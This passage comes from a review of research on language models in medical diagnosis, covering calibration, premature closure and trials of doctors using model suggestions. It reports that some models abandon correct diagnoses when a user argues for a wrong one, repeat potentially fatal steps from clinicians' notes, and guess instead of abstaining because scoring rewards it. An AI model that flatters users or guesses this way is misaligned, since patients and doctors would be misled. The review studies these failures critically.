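Most calibration studies use one fixed version of each case, but a patient's record grows during the day. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the information available at a given moment an evidence state. A model has evidence-state calibration if its confidence before answering matches its chance of answering correctly, and if the two change together when the evidence changes. For two evidence states *x*₁ and *x*₂ of the same case, with confidence *c* and chance of success *p*:

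*c*(*x*₂) − *c*(*x*₁) ≈ *p*(*x*₂) − *p*(*x*₁)

A model can be well calibrated overall even if its confidence doesn't show when it needs more information. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time from a patient's history alone and 100% of the time once it has the biopsy result. If the two situations are equally common and its confidence is 60% in both, that confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't show that the biopsy is needed.

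The researchers' training method, SuffiCE, splits each case into parts, such as history, examination and scans, and combines the parts in different ways. The model answers ten times from each combination, and the share of correct answers becomes the training target. The researchers then prompt the model to choose between A (answer now) and S (seek more information), read the probabilities of those two tokens, and train the model until the probability of A matches the target. At the bedside, the model would give this probability before answering, without needing the correct diagnosis.

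One test case was a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show that the bowel is blocked, but only a biopsy confirms the cause.

| Evidence shown | Correct answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
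| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model was almost certain regardless of the information it was given. After training, its confidence rose sharply only when the biopsy was included, but its 50% confidence based on the history alone was still far too high.

Li and colleagues tested SuffiCE with four models on emergency records from MIMIC-IV, US medical exam cases and general knowledge questions. It lowered the Brier score by 20% to 60% compared with the same confidence measure before training. Simply rescaling the untrained model's confidence achieved much of that gain, and SuffiCE's score was only 5% to 28% lower than the rescaled one. SuffiCE also raised the AUROC by up to 0.16, which rescaling can't do because it doesn't change which answers the model is most confident about. Training worked better when it included incomplete cases than when it used only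 complete ones.

On the hospital records, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rose from 0.25–0.35 to 0.39–0.47, so confidence still followed the evidence only loosely. Those records covered only the four abdominal diseases from Hager's study, and the model chose among those four. The researchers prepared the evidence combinations in advance, so nobody has yet tested the method on a patient whose results arrive one by one. SuffiCE also estimates only whether the model's answer will be right. After this training, a model could be correctly 72% confident in the first diagnosis on its list and still give embolism a 1% probability when the true probability is 5%.

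### Where models are overconfident

The evidence for overconfidence is strongest for questions that are hard or have no correct option. GPT-6 Sol, a recent model, was overconfident on both kinds, and the vignettes and journal cases resemble diagnosis more than exam questions do. Neither GPT-6 Sol nor GPT-6 Luna was overconfident on the Spanish exam, so the claim that language models are overconfident is too broad. Claims that models are overconfident when evidence conflicts or a disease is critical are based on small models and a handful of cases.

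For must-not-miss diseases, it matters more whether a disease given a 1% probability is present in about 1% of such cases. The rheumatology, exam and journal-case studies all measured confidence in the answer the model chose, so they provide almost no evidence about the small probabilities lower in the list. Testing those would take thousands of real patients, with a stated probability for each dangerous disease and careful follow-up to find out who had it.

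## What makes a model settle on a diagnosis too early?

One cause of premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early, is anchoring, which means giving early information too much weight when later findings contradict it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a patient known to have epilepsy who collapses, and whose heart tracing shows complete heart block, a failure of electrical conduction in the heart. The block explains the collapse, but a model may still answer "seizure" because the epilepsy came first.

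Researchers test for premature closure by changing one feature of a case, such as a doctor's opinion or a single finding, and comparing the model's answers. A wrong answer alone isn't enough evidence, because the model may lack information about the disease.

### A wrong diagnosis from a doctor

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 NEJM cases, first alone and then with a clinician's differential that left out the correct diagnosis. The models' own lists included the correct diagnosis less often when they were given the clinician's differential, and the table shows by how much.

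| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 |

This effect has shrunk more clearly than any other in this section, but it hasn't disappeared. The clinician's notes also proposed harmful next steps, and expert raters judged some of them potentially fatal. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, compared with 26% for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro.

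A model that resists wrong suggestions is useful only if it still accepts correct ones. Lopez's team tested both by arguing for the correct diagnosis when a model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when it had chosen correctly. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when its first answer was wrong and 97% when it was correct, so a doctor could infer almost nothing from its agreement about who was right. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting switched 26% and 6% of the time, respectively. Its agreement was informative, but the model rejected about three-quarters of the valid corrections, and ignoring a good argument is also a form of premature closure. Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 34% to 43% of runs, depending on its reasoning setting.

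A wrong suggestion can also mislead models more when it is attributed to clinicians than to laypeople. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had seven mostly small models diagnose 1,035 cases, then presented the same wrong disease as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or medically untrained neighbours. On the 600 exam cases, average accuracy was 51.5% after the neighbours' suggestion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the researchers repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 71.8% with neighbours and 64.9% with clinicians.

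Some deference to clinicians is reasonable, because a doctor may have seen something that isn't in the text. But some models give a doctor's opinion too much weight. On one set of skin cases, Med42-70B, a model tuned for medicine, was right 71.7% of the time after the suggestion from neighbours and 14.1% after the one from clinicians.

A confident but misleading statement can make a model settle on a diagnosis too early. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports a 2026 study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues, who tested ten models on radiology questions with four options each. An expert-sounding misleading statement lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on questions with images. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the models must often have followed the misleading statement on the image questions.

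The misleading opinion in a hospital record may come from an old note or from the model itself. In Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care experiment, risk estimates that models had written earlier swayed the models' later answers.

### The patient's main complaint

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models rate urgency, which is a different task from diagnosis. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read 425 simulated conversations between a triage nurse and a patient and rated the patient's urgency from 1 to 5 at five points in each conversation. The researchers scored agreement with the correct rating on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

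The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when given the complete written record. They scored lower in the conversations, and hearing more of the conversation hardly helped. Deleting the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the score by up to 0.21, while deleting later exchanges barely changed it. On 50 of the conversations, the researchers also let models and clinicians choose when to commit to a rating. Three clinicians generally waited longer than the models and scored 0.89 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 for the best model.

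Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, but when they moved the opening exchange to the end, the models' final scores were about the same as with the normal order. The models therefore seem to rely too heavily on the complaint itself, wherever it appears. Order still matters somewhat, since shuffling the whole conversation changed the scores, and Hager's team had found order effects in older models.

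### Irrelevant details

In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), researchers retold 1,000 exam cases in three voices: clinical, socioeconomic and cultural. In one case, eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease, a rare dementia, when they read the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations, when they read the cultural one. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the researchers found no sign that the way the story was told swayed them less. A retelling changes many words at once, so the medical content may not have stayed exactly the same.

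Adding a label to an otherwise identical case is a cleaner test. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, presenting each without a label and with each of 32 sociodemographic labels. They asked about triage, further tests, treatment and the need for a mental health assessment. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and on several measures it seemed worse. However, the study measured decisions about care rather than diagnoses.

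A striking but misleading fact had a smaller effect in the radiology study, at least on text questions. According to RSNA, it lowered average accuracy by about four points on those questions but by about 40 points on questions with images.

### Missing findings

If a model answers without a finding it needs, rather than asking for it as a doctor can, it has to assume something about the finding or invent it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving an amputated limb, on which blood pressure can't be measured. OpenAI's o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a specialised cuff, which doesn't exist.

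Kim's team wrote 100 questions designed so that habitual answers would be wrong, and 53 of them included an option to seek more information. Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the overall score combines questions that test for missing information with questions that contain other traps. Li, Shung and Stadie isolated the effect of missing information better by withholding parts of the same case. This hardly lowered their untrained model's confidence in its diagnosis of the boy with Hirschsprung disease.

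*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested newer models on 181 health questions that physicians had marked as low-risk but lacking necessary context. GPT-5.4 answered 73% of them without seeking clarification, and DeepSeek R1 answered 96%. The researchers counted all of these answers as premature closure, which is too broad. In one example, a patient mentions recurrent hand tremors and Grok 3 responds with a detailed differential, interim advice and a recommendation to see a doctor, which is hardly settling on a diagnosis too early. The result is better evidence that models seldom ask questions than that they fix on one disease.

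### A familiar pattern

A model sometimes misses a decisive finding in the text because the rest of the case looks so much like a common disease. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 5,383 pairs of synthetic cases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the findings that separate two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes.

GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. When the decisive findings in those cases were changed, it still gave the original diagnosis 52% of the time. The rate was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In more than a third of its errors, GPT-5 ignored the decisive findings altogether. Pulmonary embolism was among the diseases with the highest rates of this error, because its symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as anxiety.

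Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two diseases were almost equally probable, so these rates don't apply to ordinary patients. But the error is harder to excuse in such cases, because changing the decisive findings should have been enough to make the other disease more likely. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and judged 96% of them valid.

*Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes a simpler example. ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, often cause a dry cough. Models blamed the drug for a patient's cough even though the order of events in the prompt ruled the drug out. MAI-DxO's Dr Challenger role is meant to catch such contradictions.

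### Script concordance testing

The opposite mistake is to change a diagnosis too much because of a weak finding. Script concordance testing, a method from medical education, covers both errors. The test-taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then gets one new fact and judges whether the diagnosis is now more likely, less likely or unchanged. The score reflects how closely the answers match those of a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008).

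Suppose the diagnosis is aortic dissection and the new fact is a normal troponin, which barely changed the probability of dissection in the chest pain example. The answers run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Of ten experts, six choose 0, three choose −1 and one chooses +1. Under the usual scoring, 0 earns a full point, −1 earns half a point (3/6), +1 earns a sixth of a point, and −2 and +2 earn nothing.

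McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions, from ten sets covering several specialties, to ten models and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives these scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
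| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose the extreme answers too often, and often shifted their belief when the new fact should not have changed it. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible. The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* also reported that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, so not all reasoning models have this problem.

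The test measures agreement with doctors, who can be wrong, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean it was right about two-thirds of the time. A panel that overestimated the probability of infection in the urinary case, as most practitioners did, would penalise a model for giving the correct answer. O1-preview underreacted to the positive breast cancer test, so it doesn't always overreact.

These results seem to conflict with those from the triage conversations, where new information hardly improved the ratings, possibly because in a script concordance question the model is given a single fact and asked what it changes, while in a conversation it has to pick out the important fact itself. If so, a model could revise its list too much when asked directly how a new result affects each disease on it, and too little when not asked.

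### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models reason through exam questions or recognise familiar answers. They took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

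All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4% and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. The other three models fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

Fang, Chen and colleagues found that average exam accuracy fell from 76.9% when models were given answer options to 57.0% when they weren't. The drop shows that a model's exam score depends partly on seeing the expected answer among the options, whereas a doctor has no such list when making a differential diagnosis.

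Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would score the same on both versions. But the altered question is harder even for someone who reasons well, because it requires rejecting every other option instead of recognising one good answer. Exam questions usually ask for the best available answer, which encourages people and models to choose the closest match. The study included no doctors, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to models. DeepSeek-R1 still answered 57 of the 68 altered questions correctly, which it could hardly have done by recognising familiar answers alone.

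No exact repeat on current models is available, but GPT-6 Sol failed to choose "None of the above" in the rheumatology study, which suggests that the weakness persists.

### Does scoring reward guessing?

One explanation for premature closure is that models learn to guess because guessing pays. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worthwhile when:

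*p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

This is the test threshold formula with a benefit of 1 and a harm of *k*. Most exams and benchmarks set *k* to zero, so guessing is worthwhile even with a 5% chance of being right. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Training that rewards only correct answers creates the same incentive to guess.

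Handler and colleagues tested part of this argument by removing the correct option from half of a set of exam questions and allowing the models to abstain. In a second run, they also told the models to abstain unless highly confident. The table shows how often each model still chose a wrong option on the US exam questions.

| Model | Standard instructions | Told to abstain unless highly confident |
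|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% |

For every model except Grok 3, accuracy on the intact questions hardly changed with the instruction, falling by an average of one percentage point. The models could therefore have abstained more often with little loss of accuracy, but didn't do so by default, which fits the guessing argument. Some of the remaining answers may also have been defensible, since Bedi's clinician confirmed only 68 of 100 similarly altered questions.

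The researchers changed only the instructions, so the experiment can't show that training caused the habit. A model may also answer because it fails to detect that the correct option is missing. Training the same model under different scoring rules would give better evidence. The SuffiCE training, which lowered a model's confidence on incomplete cases, comes closest to this.

Changing the scoring rule after training doesn't solve the problem either. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a 200-case radiology test that allows "I don't know" and penalises confident errors. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models scored 758. But the score combines accuracy with confidence, so some of the gap may come from misread images.

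### Comparison with doctors

Doctors invented the term "premature closure" to describe their own mistake of settling on a diagnosis too early, and wrong advice lowers their accuracy too. Early studies found similar biases in models. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on ten pairs of cases. Both versions of each case contained the same facts, but one was worded to trigger a particular bias. GPT-4 was highly susceptible to these biases.

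Doctors and models can have similar biases and still fail on different cases. In the study by Kim and colleagues, physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions, out of 100, that most of them got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on those 20, although the physicians did better overall. A doctor and a model may therefore catch some of each other's errors if each reaches a diagnosis before seeing the other's. Consulting a second model may help less, because the models in the triage conversations agreed with one another more than with the correct ratings.

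## What happens when a doctor reads the list?

Doctors and models can fail on different cases, so a doctor who reads a model's list could do better than either alone. That works only if the doctor accepts the list when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Researchers have found doctors following wrong lists and ignoring right ones.

### Two early studies

McDuff and colleagues had 20 US internists work through the 302 NEJM cases on which they also tested AMIE. Two internists read each case and wrote up to ten diagnoses without help. One then revised their own list using internet search and other usual resources, while the other did the same but could also question AMIE. The correct diagnosis appeared in 36.1% of the lists written without help, 44.4% of those revised with search and 51.7% of those revised with AMIE. AMIE's own lists included it in 59.1% of cases.

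Nearly all of AMIE's advantage over search came from diagnoses lower in the list. The internists put the correct diagnosis first in 25.2% of cases with AMIE and 24.3% with search. Their lists were also slightly longer with AMIE, averaging 7.6 entries instead of 6.9. Adding a forgotten disease is useful, but AMIE hardly helped the internists decide which disease was most likely, even though AMIE's own lists had the correct one first in 29.2% of cases.

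In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians, about half of them residents, an hour to work on up to six of the unpublished landmark cases. Everyone could use their normal resources, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

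Doctors with GPT-4 may have done so much worse than GPT-4 alone because they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that Goh's team tested none of these explanations. The comparison also favoured the model, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several rounds while the doctors had to write their own.

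### Has the gap closed?

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reused the six cases with 70 other US physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to make its own analysis of each case, compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and criticise both. Some doctors saw the model's analysis before writing their own answer, and others saw it afterwards.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants, mostly French kidney specialists, diagnosed up to ten difficult kidney cases. One group worked alone. The other group answered first, then read a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers.

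*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Many of the questions were about diagnosis, and others were about treatment.

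*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a setting closer to an ordinary visit. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly selected subset, a program based on GPT-4o listened and displayed a changing list of diagnoses. The paper's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the program.

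| Trial | Measure | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answer | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | – |

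The 87.5% for CORA is calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers that Chanda and colleagues report. The table shows the mean for Everett and colleagues' model alone, but they also report a median of about 90%.

In Goh's trial, GPT-4 closed about a ninth of the gap between the doctors' unaided score and the model's own. The share was about half in Bentegeac's trial and 70% in Chanda's. In Everett's, it was 58% when the doctor answered first and 83% when the model did. The gap has narrowed, but in most trials it hasn't closed. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the aided doctors and the model, but they had only 30 answers from the model alone, too few to detect a modest gap.

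Some of these comparisons favor the model. Doctors in Everett's trial scored 75% on their first answers, before they saw the model's analysis, so part of their later gain may have come from a second look at the case. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement on Goh's result, but 39% of their participants already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's, and this experience may also have helped.

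Bentegeac's control group had no other resources to consult, which makes the benefit of GPT-5 look larger than it would in a hospital with search engines and textbooks. In the group that received suggestions, only 25.4% of first answers were right, compared with 37.2% in the control group, although random assignment should have made these figures similar. The gap may be due to chance, or doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore better evidence of GPT-5's benefit than the 32-point rise within the aided group.

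One trial does report that people using a model outperformed the model alone. In the preprint *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned medical students to use either a language model or conventional resources. They reported that the students with the model were also significantly more accurate than those without it, but took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287.

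That result is unusual. *RareLens* (2026), which describes a model for rare diseases, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. The shortfall tended to be largest when the AI alone was better than the person, which is now common on written cases. Doctors who used RareLens improved substantially but still did worse than the model alone.

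### Faster but no more accurate

In September 2026, MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* reported that Prof. Valmed, a diagnostic language model certified for sale in the European Union, had saved doctors time without making them more accurate. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, describes the model as retrieval-augmented, which means it looks up documents before answering.

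The primary paper is a preprint on the ALLIANCE trial, for which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatology specialists. Each physician diagnosed three published cases: Cogan syndrome (an inflammation of the eyes and inner ears), dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. The physicians answered each case once without help and again with either Prof. Valmed or conventional resources. According to the trial record on Syfrah, the control group could use any resource except language models.

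Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that the share of cases in which physicians put the right diagnosis first rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after they used Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% after they used conventional resources. Physicians averaged 94 seconds per case with Prof. Valmed and 206 seconds without it.

Prof. Valmed alone also put the right diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases. The physicians who used it had little to gain, because colleagues with ordinary resources already did as well as the program. The trial is therefore good evidence that certification doesn't guarantee better diagnoses, but weak evidence about whether a more accurate model would help. It included only three diseases, all rare, so its results may not apply to everyday rheumatology. Saving almost two minutes per case is still a benefit if accuracy stays the same.

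The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. After they used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so their overconfidence grew from about 17 to 24 percentage points. Confidence also rose in the control group, so looking anything up may raise confidence.

### Ignoring a right answer

Much of the remaining gap exists because doctors reject correct advice. In Bentegeac's trial, doctors first gave a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5's suggestion was right, and they corrected only 85 of them (48%) after seeing it. In Chanda's study, physicians corrected 110 of 171 such errors (64%). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports correction rates from 35.4% to 47.2% for individual physicians.

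In these tests, the doctors would often have scored higher by copying the model. Physicians who accepted every answer from CORA would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than they were. Rejecting the model's advice can still be reasonable, since a doctor can't tell from the list alone whether the model is right.

The overall effect of advice on accuracy depends on how often the doctor and model disagree and how the doctor responds:

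change in accuracy ≈ P(doctor wrong, model right) × *r* − P(doctor right, model wrong) × *s*

Here *r* is the share of useful corrections the doctor accepts, and *s* is the share of correct diagnoses the doctor gives up for wrong advice. In Chanda's study, 23.2% of physicians' answers were wrong when CORA was right, and *r* was 64.3%, which gives a gain of 14.9 points. Another 6.5% were right when CORA was wrong, and *s* was 35.4%, which gives a loss of 2.3 points. The actual net gain was 11.8 points rather than 12.6, because physicians also changed six correct answers to wrong ones when CORA had been right.

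The loss was small mainly because CORA was seldom wrong. When it wrongly contradicted a correct answer, the physicians abandoned that answer more than a third of the time. Like top-*k* accuracy, the formula gives every diagnosis equal weight, so correcting the diagnoses of five harmless rashes and abandoning one correct diagnosis of melanoma would count as a net gain of four.

### Following a wrong answer

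*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to judge their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

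Physicians who received error-free recommendations had an average reasoning score of 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

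These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If scores in the other three cases were unaffected, the average loss in the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points in the reasoning score.

However, the trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, not with no advice. Some physicians given flawed recommendations may have done worse because they lacked the help the others received, not because they gave up a correct diagnosis of their own. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these effects. The 20 hours of training didn't prevent the loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced it.

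Good advice can make as large a difference. Bentegeac and colleagues cite another trial, which Qazi and colleagues ran in a lower-middle-income country. Doctors who had taken an AI-literacy course scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

Cusacovich and colleagues measured how often doctors would have made the model's mistakes anyway. During unaided consultations, their program still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them. When the program's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations, compared with 38.8% for doctors who hadn't seen it. The same symptoms can mislead both the doctor and the program. The program accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance. A study that counts every shared mistake as automation bias will therefore overestimate it.

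In the most reassuring result, Bentegeac and colleagues found that only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the doctor saw a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers in that group, including those for which GPT-5's suggestion was also correct. If so, doctors gave in to wrong advice at a higher rate than one in 69, though that rate is still based on a single error.

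### Before or after the doctor's own list

Everett and colleagues found no clear advantage in asking doctors to commit to a list before they see the model's, although this order should protect their independent judgement. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, which could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 16.

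*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* also reports substantial gains whether doctors received the model's input during or after their own reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research on decision support in which suggestions helped significantly only if doctors saw them before forming their first hypotheses.

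A doctor who goes first can also influence the model. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, compared with 3% when the model went first. GPT-4 had instructions to disregard the doctor's input and analyse the case independently. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little evidence, but a doctor may read the agreement as confirmation.

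If the model goes first, the risk is instead that the doctor adopts its list. Everett's trial can't show how often this happened, because the doctors in that group didn't record their own thinking before they saw the model's. Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Most of the drops were one point out of four, but the researchers didn't estimate whether any would have harmed a patient.

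### Explanations, citations and ranks

Spitzer's team compared formats for the advice by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 NEJM cases from a short text and one or two scans. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses, or with step-by-step reasoning.

| Format | Gain in accuracy over no help | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
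|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% first, 80% in the list | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

The last column covers only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis, or the first entry in its list, was wrong. The ranges reflect whether its explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot errors, while a list makes them more likely to choose from what it contains. They relate this to older research which found that people overlook missing branches in fault trees, diagrams of the ways something can fail. Similarly, a list of five diagnoses can look complete even if it omits a pulmonary embolism.

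That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The first entry in GPT-4's list was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and its step-by-step answer was wrong in four, so the two formats didn't expose radiologists to the same errors. The researchers also didn't measure how often radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone.

In the cases where every format was right or every format was wrong, accuracy was 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with the reasoning. Restricting the analysis to these cases removed the advantage of reasoning, but it also excluded the cases in which the format had changed GPT-4's answer. Reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. Part of its benefit may be that GPT-4 diagnosed better when it reasoned first.

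Other studies give less reason to trust explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

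Citations had a similarly mixed effect in Chanda's study. The table shows how physicians responded when they disagreed with CORA and either the physician or CORA was right.

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

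The physicians were right to give citations some weight, because CORA was correct more often when its sources supported its answer. But a source can support a wrong answer, for example by accurately describing a disease the patient doesn't have. The 23 cases show when physicians gave in to CORA's errors, but they don't show that the citations were the cause, because the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random. Some wrong answers were probably more plausible than others, which may have led physicians to judge both those answers and their citations more favourably.

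None of these experiments compared lists with and without ranks, or with and without stated probabilities. Removing the ranks might stop doctors from deferring to the first entry, but it would also hide useful information when the model's order is good. A stated probability could help a doctor decide when to doubt the model, if it is well calibrated. Spitzer's comparison of formats doesn't establish either effect, because the ranked list differed from the other answers in length, number of diagnoses and the accuracy of its first entry.

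## What has happened in clinics and with patients?

The trials in which doctors read a model's list of possible diagnoses used written or acted cases, so nobody's health depended on the answers. Researchers have since studied language models in working clinics. The largest of these studies come from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship instead of a medical degree.

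### An assistant that checks the clinician

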